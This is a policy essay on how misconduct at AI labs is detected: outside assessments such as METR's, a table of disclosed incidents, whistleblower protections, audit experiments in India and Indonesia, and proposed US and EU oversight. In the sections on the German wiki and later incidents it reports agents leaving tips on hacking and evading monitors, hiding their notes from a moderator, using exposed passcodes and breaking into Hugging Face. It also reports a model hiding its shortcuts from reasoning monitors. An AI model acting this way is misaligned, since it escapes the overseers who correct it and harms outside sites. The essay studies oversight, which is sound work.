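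A separate complaint, made by Brinsa, is that the public got METR's verdict without the means to check it. Six weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, had warned against relying on this kind of verdict. Cotra argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make standardised safety claims that outsiders could prove false. An auditor of company accounts can apply agreed rules, so readers who know the rules have some idea of what a clean opinion means. Without such rules, readers of an AI assessment have only the investigators' judgement to go on. METR accepts that its Anthropic assessment makes the public rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

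The companies have reasonable grounds for limiting access. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Investigators can also be hacked. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers tried to reach its internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. An organisation that holds private data from several leading labs would be an obvious target for spies.

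These risks justify keeping some evidence from the public. They are a weaker reason to let the company alone decide what to withhold, because it has a commercial interest in secrecy and may want to avoid embarrassment. A third party bound by confidentiality could read both versions and rule on disputed passages.

METR's strongest defence is that even limited access has taught the public something new. Without the OpenAI investigation, people would have had only the company's account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the Anthropic study added to what had been a single public sentence about "a factor of 2". Most of the criticisms above also rely on facts that METR disclosed about its own terms. Investigators with legal powers would not need an invitation, but they did not do this work in 2026.

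### What these investigations could have caught

In the three engagements, investigators studied what AI agents might do, what some agents had done, and how fast research was moving. Company misconduct was not the main subject of any of them. How likely each was to expose misconduct anyway depends on whether the investigators would have seen it, recognised it and been able to publish it.

In the pilot, METR's staff had the expertise to recognise a false claim about a model they could test, and they had private information to compare it with. But each company supplied that information, and METR does not describe a way of checking that it was complete. Publication was the weakest step, because a company caught in serious misconduct could have left before the report appeared. For misconduct serious enough to make a company leave, the chance of publication was close to zero, and so was d.

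The main limit on the OpenAI investigation was what the investigators could see. Raw transcripts gave them a fair chance of noticing a false account of what the agents did during the agreed period, but almost no chance of catching misconduct by the company's staff. In a hypothetical case where an engineer noticed the message board on 9 July and a manager decided to let the test continue, the evidence would be in staff messages and alert logs, and the agents' transcripts might contain no trace of it. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the investigation's scope, so a report without criticism of the staff is not evidence that they acted properly.

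The Anthropic assessment had the best chance of exposing a misleading public claim. Its team had the private version of a published report, had weeks to study it and could question employees. METR found a difference in wording, understood why it mattered and published the finding. The team was less likely to catch a broken safety rule because nobody had asked it to look for one, although an interview might have revealed one.

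Anthropic could also have kept a finding from the public. Its redaction right, as METR describes it, covers non-public information, which would seem to include a company's undisclosed breach of its own rules. METR could still have disclosed that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material, but the public might then have learned only that something important was missing.

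How much readers should infer from such a gap depends on how often honest companies leave similar ones. Suppose again that 80% of companies are honest and that every dishonest company redacts important evidence. If only 10% of honest companies do the same, a redaction should lower confidence that a company is honest from 80% to 29%. If 90% of them do, confidence should fall only to 78%. In Kenya, the court could hold the electoral commission's refusal to open its records against it because the judges had ordered the commission to open them. When an AI company routinely withholds most of the important evidence for commercial reasons, one more redaction raises little suspicion.

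In another exercise, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents, as it stood on or before 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in actual use, but METR has not verified this. The exercise suggests a way to test how good outside investigators are. A company could have a neutral party plant false entries in copies of its records, without telling the investigators which entries were false. If they found and reported six out of ten, that would be a first rough measurement of d, at least for that kind of misconduct and for investigators who knew they were being tested.

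## How has misconduct at AI labs come to light so far?

METR's three engagements in 2026 mostly concerned AI models rather than the conduct of the companies that made them. The public has learned of possible misconduct mainly from people who found traces on the open web, employees who talked to reporters, and the companies' own admissions. In the table below, a case counts as proven misconduct only if the company has admitted breaking a rule or a court or regulator has found that it did. The last column gives the time from the event until the public could learn of it.

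| What was hidden, misreported or wrong | Who found it | Evidence | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents left about 18,000 messages on public wikis, and OpenAI didn't tell the public. *Alleged misconduct* | Independent researchers; employees spoke to Reuters | Public edit histories, network addresses | 15 weeks |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. *Disclosed accident, though California alleges a breach of duty* | Hugging Face | Its own logs | 5 days; OpenAI's role took 10 |
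| Anthropic's models were involved in four incidents. *Disclosed accidents* | Anthropic | Its own logs | Two searches |
| Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning in training. *Disclosed accident* | Google | Its own training run | Unclear; disclosed October 2026 |
| OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark was secret. *Alleged misconduct* | The benchmark's makers disclosed it; a contractor drew attention to it | A revised acknowledgement in a paper | 6 weeks |
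| Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 on a leaderboard. *Alleged misconduct* | Users and the leaderboard's operators | Meta's small print, the model's answers | Days |
| OpenAI released a model without safeguards that its own framework seemed to require. *Alleged misconduct* | The Midas Project, a watchdog group | OpenAI's published documents | Days |
| Anthropic finished a set of required evaluations late. *Proven misconduct, but minor* | Anthropic | An internal review | Up to a year |

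In the only proven case, Anthropic admitted some very minor breaches of its safety policy when it updated the policy in October 2024. For example, it had completed a set of evaluations three days late.

No observer under contract with a company was the first to expose any of these cases, partly because of what companies ask observers to examine. METR and Redwood Research had investigators at OpenAI in August 2026, but the dates agreed for their investigation excluded nearly all of the wiki activity.

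### The German wiki

DSEwiki is a German site for software developers. By 2026 it was almost abandoned, with about 20 edits in the previous decade. That spring, OpenAI was running agents on timed web research tasks. The agents could read web pages but weren't supposed to post on them. They found that some old wikis let a visitor change a page with the kind of request that normally only loads it, and they used this to leave notes for one another.

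Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents began posting on DSEwiki on 24 May, after making test edits on another wiki on 11 May. A moderator noticed on 2 June and deleted the pages as spam. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ.

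The notes contained answers and links to sources. They also included tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that on 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki as a person would. The editing stopped the next day, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

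The public did not learn of this until September. After the Hugging Face attack, four researchers led by a group called the Nightingale collective searched the internet for other traces of AI agents. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of website an agent might be able to write to when it was only supposed to read, and its suggestions included early wikis. The researchers found DSEwiki, rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history and published everything on 4 September.

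Their case for blaming OpenAI was circumstantial but strong. About half of the 3,700 account names referred to the company, although anyone can choose a name like "OpenAIResearcher". Nearly all the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service. The best evidence was that the posting stopped just after people on OpenAI's network visited.

Published counts of the messages differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, gives more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages, and Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote of nearly 20,000. SiliconANGLE's breakdown best explains these figures. It lists roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, the German wiki, and 18,000 on all the sites in the researchers' report. The 15,000 figure is a minimum, those who give 18,000 for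 DSEwiki alone seem to have used the total for all sites, and the senator probably rounded up. The reported durations are also consistent, since DSEwiki was in use for just under six weeks and the whole episode, from the first test edit elsewhere, lasted seven and a half.

The moderator saw the posts within nine days but took them for spam. OpenAI's staff apparently saw them and understood what they were by 21 June, but the company said nothing publicly. The researchers also understood what the posts were, and were the first to make them public, 15 weeks after the agents arrived.

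### What OpenAI knew and said

On the day the researchers published, Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept the incident quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Four people told Reuters that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the internal investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Willison called the denial "quite narrow", since it concerned only the lawyers. But he thought a cover-up would have made no sense, because the evidence was on dozens of public websites.

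OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. It said it had historically treated misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) as a research question to be discussed in publications. It said it had handled the Hugging Face attack differently because that attack compromised the security of two companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that filling an abandoned wiki with notes is very different from breaking into another company's servers.

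The explanation is less convincing because members of Congress had already asked OpenAI about related incidents. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar (2026) and 28 other members sent the company 23 questions, including how often models of this kind had reached the open internet without authorisation and whether other incidents had affected outside companies. OpenAI replied on 31 August. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote without describing or counting them. The researchers published on 4 September. OpenAI may have had a legalistic reason for thinking the wiki fell outside the exact questions, but it had a clear opportunity to mention the incident and didn't.

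On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a process for future disclosures and described six more cases from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to report problems internally. These changes are an improvement, but the framework is voluntary.

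By then outsiders were finding more incidents. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents operating on a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher and using exposed passcodes to get public crime statistics from an FBI site. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) points out that this report came from the website's operator, not OpenAI. According to TechSpot, OpenAI said its own wider review had found nothing as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

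### The report to Brussels

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the type of incident. The reports go to regulators, so the public may never see them.

On 7 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that OpenAI had filed a report about the German wiki (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026)). He wouldn't say when it arrived. If OpenAI filed it in June, regulators knew about the incident long before the public did, but if it filed in September, the researchers may have prompted the report.

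Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published eleven days later, contradicts this, stating that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. Regnier's statement is probably the better evidence, because he spoke on the record and several outlets carried it, while Euractiv mentions the point in passing and names no source. A late report might explain the difference. Euractiv's main story has firmer support, because the Commission confirmed to it that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, a software registry that independent researchers said the company's agents had targeted in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it couldn't confirm claims that they had tried to exploit a security flaw.

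OpenAI may not have been obliged to report either incident. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Nobody has shown that the wiki posts caused any of these. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and that the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never released. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

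Mandatory reporting also can't reveal what a company hasn't noticed. It works best when somebody else may find the incident first, because a company that stays silent then risks a fine as well as embarrassment.

### Admissions, small print and a broken promise

Companies have also disclosed accidents that outsiders would have struggled to find. Anthropic disclosed four incidents after searching its own logs, and found one of them only on a second search. The first search therefore caught at most three-quarters of the incidents, and a smaller share if both searches missed any. Anthropic deserves credit for searching twice, but its experience is a reason to doubt any company that searches once and announces that it found nothing.

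Google's case would have been even harder to detect from outside. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An outside tester who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer admitted shortcuts and might have concluded that the model had improved.

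The research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above earlier models, and Epoch added OpenAI's support to the acknowledgements in its paper the same day. A contractor's post on the forum LessWrong brought the matter to wide attention in January 2025. Epoch then said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that the company had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch called its lack of openness a mistake. There is no proof that OpenAI misused the problems, but readers could not properly judge the o3 score without knowing that the company had access to them.

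When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. Meta disclosed in its small print that the entry was an "experimental chat version", which the public couldn't download. Users noticed within days that it gave longer, chattier answers than the released model. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and later ranked the released version 32nd. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit". Leaderboard rank has little to do with safety, but a company could just as easily send safety testers a better-behaved version than the one it sells.

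In the last case, the Midas Project complained in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. The law, in force since January, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI had rated the model as high risk for cybersecurity but released it without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. Casar and colleagues pointed out in August that OpenAI had acknowledged lacking robust tests for that ability.

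The Midas Project didn't need inside access, because both the promise and the apparent breach were in OpenAI's published documents. But it couldn't enforce the law, because only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Companies can also avoid such complaints by publishing vaguer promises.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Research on ordinary companies suggests that formal auditors normally play a small part in exposing misconduct. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 report covers 1,921 fraud cases investigated around the world. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, internal audits 14%, and external audits 3%. Just over half of the tips came from employees.

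Most of those cases involved people stealing from their employers, who usually want to stop it. A lab that conceals a safety problem is more like a company that deceives its investors. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 such alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. No single group exposed more than a fifth of them. Employees accounted for 17%, journalists for 13%, regulators outside the financial markets for 13%, auditors for 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, for 7%.

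These percentages are shares of the frauds that somebody exposed, so they are not values of d. If an employee had not reported a fraud today, an auditor might have found it next month, and some frauds never begin because managers expect an audit. Even so, we should not assume that hiring an auditor makes other sources unnecessary.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. A person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. These lawsuits are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Apart from any reward, speaking out often harms an employee's career. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the person claimed to have been fired, to have quit under pressure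 or to have been given different responsibilities.

### What protects an AI lab's employees

SB 53 bars large developers from punishing staff who report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's other provisions. Staff can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

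SB 53's protection for whistleblowers has large gaps. It covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who stumbles on a problem may not qualify. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations to the government, but much of what a lab might hide is legal. SB 53 also doesn't protect people who go to the press, so it probably would not have covered the employees who told Reuters about the German wiki. Nor does it offer informants a reward. The SEC pays informants, but only for reporting breaches of securities law.

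The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and requires an employer who punishes a whistleblower to prove that the report was not the reason. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. However, the directive may be little help to staff employed in San Francisco, where the leading American labs do most of their work.

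Contracts can stop people from speaking out regardless of what the law says. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice and said it had never taken anyone's shares. According to Longterm Wiki, a US senator wrote to OpenAI that August about non-disclosure agreements that allegedly prevented staff from taking safety concerns to regulators.

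### What letters and lawsuits can obtain

Members of Congress can write to a company and ask for anything, but they can't compel an answer. In an August letter, Casar asked OpenAI for the logs of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied by pointing to its own blog post, a conference talk and the report by METR and Redwood Research. Casar objected that access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the logs, and listed nine unanswered questions, including whether anyone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. Blumenthal asked OpenAI when it learned about the wikis and when it told its board's safety committee.

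The letters still put specific questions on record, so people can compare a vague answer with what the company knew if the facts emerge later. Committees can go further by issuing legally binding subpoenas. Representative Pat Ryan promised hearings if Democrats won the House in November 2026. Democrats won both chambers, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas once they take control in January.

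The AI Office has stronger powers than a member of Congress writing alone. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information. But Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents.

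A lawsuit can expose more of a company's files than any of these. In the American process called discovery, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. The law firm Steptoe suggests that the notes AI agents write to one another could also have legal consequences, since the federal rule on documents covers data. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI produced evidence that no model evaluation would have found. Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, testified in October 2025 about a 52-page memo from 2023 that accused chief executive Sam Altman of a pattern of lying.

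California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. To prove this, the state will want to know who received warnings and what they did. Casar asserted in a September letter that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the tests continued both times. METR's investigators had no mandate to examine how managers responded, but that would be an obvious subject for questions under oath. Fifteen states had already demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence. Those demands could prove important, given that election officials in Russia and India could lawfully destroy camera footage before a challenger had seen it.

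The suit is less than three weeks old, and its claims are still allegations. Discovery can take years, judges often keep commercial documents confidential, and a settlement could end the case before the public sees them.

Companies can use discovery too. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profit groups that had criticised it. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, wrote in a public thread quoted by Fortune (2025) that the demand amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the company. OpenAI may have had a legitimate interest in whether Musk was funding its critics, which Johnston denied. But an employee thinking of contacting a watchdog group now has to consider that the company might obtain their messages.

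### The cases nobody found

The table includes only misconduct that became public, so it is a poor guide to how often labs misbehave or which lab is worst. OpenAI appears in half the rows partly because the researchers who searched the web started from an OpenAI attack and because many of its agents used the company's name. Other companies' models can behave in similar ways. According to Steptoe, agents in cyber tests run by Britain's AISI turned a public code repository into a message board, and most of them ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5. Companies that search their logs and publish the results also look worse in such a table than companies that don't search.

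Some kinds of misconduct leave no public trace. If OpenAI's agents had used a private server, the Nightingale researchers would have had nothing to find. If a manager ordered a weak test or deleted an alarming result, it would probably take an employee or a court order to expose it. Most delays in the table are short, from days to a few months, but the table can't yet include cases that will take five years to emerge.

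*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, estimates that only about a third of frauds at ordinary companies come to light. The estimate is based on companies that had to find new auditors after Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002. These companies came under unusually close scrutiny, and more fraud emerged. If they had been no more dishonest than other companies, the extra fraud shows how much people normally miss. The true share that comes to light would be even lower if the closer scrutiny also missed some fraud.

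If the same were true of AI labs, d, the probability that misconduct comes to light, would be about 0.33 for all sources combined. Someone who was 80% confident that a lab was honest should become about 86% confident after hearing of no scandal there. But the 0.33 comes from listed companies, which have had audited accounts, securities regulators and paid informants for decades. AI labs have had most of the equivalents for less than a year, if at all, so their d could well be lower.

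## Who should choose, pay and empower the observers?

METR carried out its investigations in 2026 because AI companies invited it. Commercial auditors usually depend on their clients for both access and fees, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the next contract. Economists have tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor, but they studied audits of factory smoke, not AI companies.

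### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant normally hires and pays its own auditor, who must be certified by the state's pollution regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test another system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

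The new system differed in four ways:

- A lottery assigned the auditor, so a plant couldn't pick a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

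Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest firms. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

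These figures show that a clean report was weak evidence of compliance under the old system. If every violation the auditors reported was real, they caught 7 of every 59 violators, so d was about 0.12. A pass raised the chance that a plant was compliant from 41% to only 44%. If the new system had cut false passes at the same plants by 80%, a pass would have raised that chance to about 80%.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. Random assignment alone might have achieved little, since an auditor with a secure fee and no fear of rechecks could still have invented readings.

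Sending more inspectors worked less well. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second experiment in Gujarat by the same four economists, which doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's staff already had a good idea of which plants were worst, and the visits they chose themselves found more extreme violators than the random ones did. This suggests that someone other than the AI company should choose its auditor, but that auditors should be free to follow their suspicions as well as draw records at random.

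### Roads in Indonesia

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) compared professional audits with public monitoring in 608 Indonesian villages, each building a road with government money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Olken arranged for randomly chosen villages to learn before construction began that they were certain to be audited. In other randomly chosen villages, residents got invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some also got anonymous comment forms.

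Engineers then dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what each road should have cost, and compared this with what officials said they had spent. The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share of spending from roughly 28% to 20%. The invitations brought more people to the meetings but had little average effect on how much money went missing. They reduced missing wages, which workers could easily notice, but not missing materials.

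People outside AI companies are in a similar position to those villagers. Users noticed that Meta's leaderboard model behaved differently from the one they could download, because they could compare the two. They have no comparable way to notice that a company skipped a test.

Even when villages were certain to be audited, about a fifth of the money went missing in those Olken studied. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which rarely amounted to proof of theft. Villages expecting an audit also gave more project jobs to relatives of the officials in charge, so some of the corruption seems to have changed form.

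### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company should set up. The company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, and hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check it again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

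The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they have until 31 December to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. The auditor has no deadline for finishing.

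The deadline for hiring an auditor is a month earlier than the deadline for the standards the auditor will check. Each company will write those standards itself, so a company with weak standards could pass an honest audit.

The accord leaves the choice of auditor to the company. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that left out its biggest risks. None of the published commitments requires the company to release the auditor's findings, so the public may learn only that an audit took place.

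Another auditor warns in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that without rules, careful firms will lose business to careless ones. Desai's company sells AI audits, and both writers could profit from rules that favour established firms. But Gujarat's auditors faced the same pressure, and their reports suggest that the warning is justified.

There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The task force has since sounded tougher. In October it told labs to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

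The accord's defenders can reasonably say it got six competitors to accept outside auditors within months, while Congress has passed nothing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a start, and the signatories accepted that some of its measures might eventually become law. The first useful test will come in January, when outsiders can ask each company whom it hired, what the contract covers and who may read the report.

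### What existing laws require

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to hire an auditor. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't require an independent audit either.

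The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models, and companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. A company can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company still chooses the evaluator. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025.

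Article 92 of the Act takes that choice away from the company. If documents don't establish whether a company has complied, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model, including source code, and fine a company that refuses. An evaluation would be a natural next step if OpenAI and Anthropic give inadequate answers to the Commission's October requests for information. Article 92 probably grants the strongest existing legal power to examine a frontier model, although that power concerns the model more than its developers' conduct.

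### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce license "independent verification organisations" to assess AI companies. According to Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), every very large developer would have to retain one to assess continuously whether its safety framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, an unofficial summary, puts the threshold for a very large developer at $5 billion in revenue.

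The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says a separate auditor would certify that the company follows its framework. This division of work would help when a company loosens a safety rule instead of breaking it, because a licensed verifier could still find the new rule inadequate.

Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, wants verifiers to compete for business and lose their licences if they perform badly. Competition could make verifiers faster and more skilled, but it could also make them lenient, because their customers are the companies they assess. Gujarat's pollution auditors competed for business and needed the regulator's approval, but they passed most of the plants that broke the limit.

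American accounting had a similar problem. Arthur Andersen, a licensed auditor, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting for it. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also created a board to inspect auditors' work, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

The FRONTIER Act has conflict-of-interest rules, according to PolicyRisk, but a developer that hires its own verifier can still choose a lenient one. Congress could keep the licences but have the Under Secretary assign a verifier to each developer, paid from a common fund that developers contribute to. A second verifier would repeat a random part of the work. This would be close to the system that succeeded in Gujarat.

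OpenAI has endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill was referred to House committees on 23 July, the last action recorded in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Government testers

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put the Department of Energy, which already runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories, in charge of testing AI models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most powerful models to join a federal testing programme and supply code, training data and model weights on request. Developers that refused to participate or deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric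 Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would attack the models as a determined adversary might and, where feasible, arrange blind evaluations and third-party tests.

This would end testers' dependence on companies for money and invitations. Training data could reveal more than the finished model can. But a testing programme might not expose a hidden theft or a manager who ignored a warning unless officials also read internal records and interviewed staff.

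The senators introduced the bill in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, published her own principles in October 2026, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that they also include federal testing. Cantwell is in line to chair the committee when Democrats take control of the Senate, so some version of federal testing may get a hearing in 2027.

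### An investigator with subpoena power

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with serious accidents in other forms of transport. It is independent of the agency that regulates airlines, and it can subpoena documents and testimony. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't punish anyone. Its reports on the cause can't serve as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes people more willing to speak openly. Airlines and aircraft makers contribute technical experts to an investigation, but the board writes the conclusions.

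The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a similar board for algorithms in 2016. When investigating an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, the board could set its own dates and questions, demand the staff messages and alert records that METR had no mandate to examine, and return as often as it needed. OpenAI would not decide which passages the public could read, though the board would still have to protect genuine secrets.

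The United States has tried a weaker version for computer security. In 2022 the government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board on the NTSB's model but without subpoena power. The board's 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service exposed a misleading public statement by Microsoft about how the attackers had probably obtained a crucial key. Microsoft admitted to the board in November 2023 that the statement was inaccurate but didn't correct it until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

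That is close to the kind of misconduct that outside observers of AI labs would need to find. The board found it with Microsoft's cooperation, but a less cooperative company could have refused to answer. The board was also easy to shut down. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed all its members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign. An AI investigator would need members with fixed terms and a budget that officials couldn't cut because its work annoyed them.

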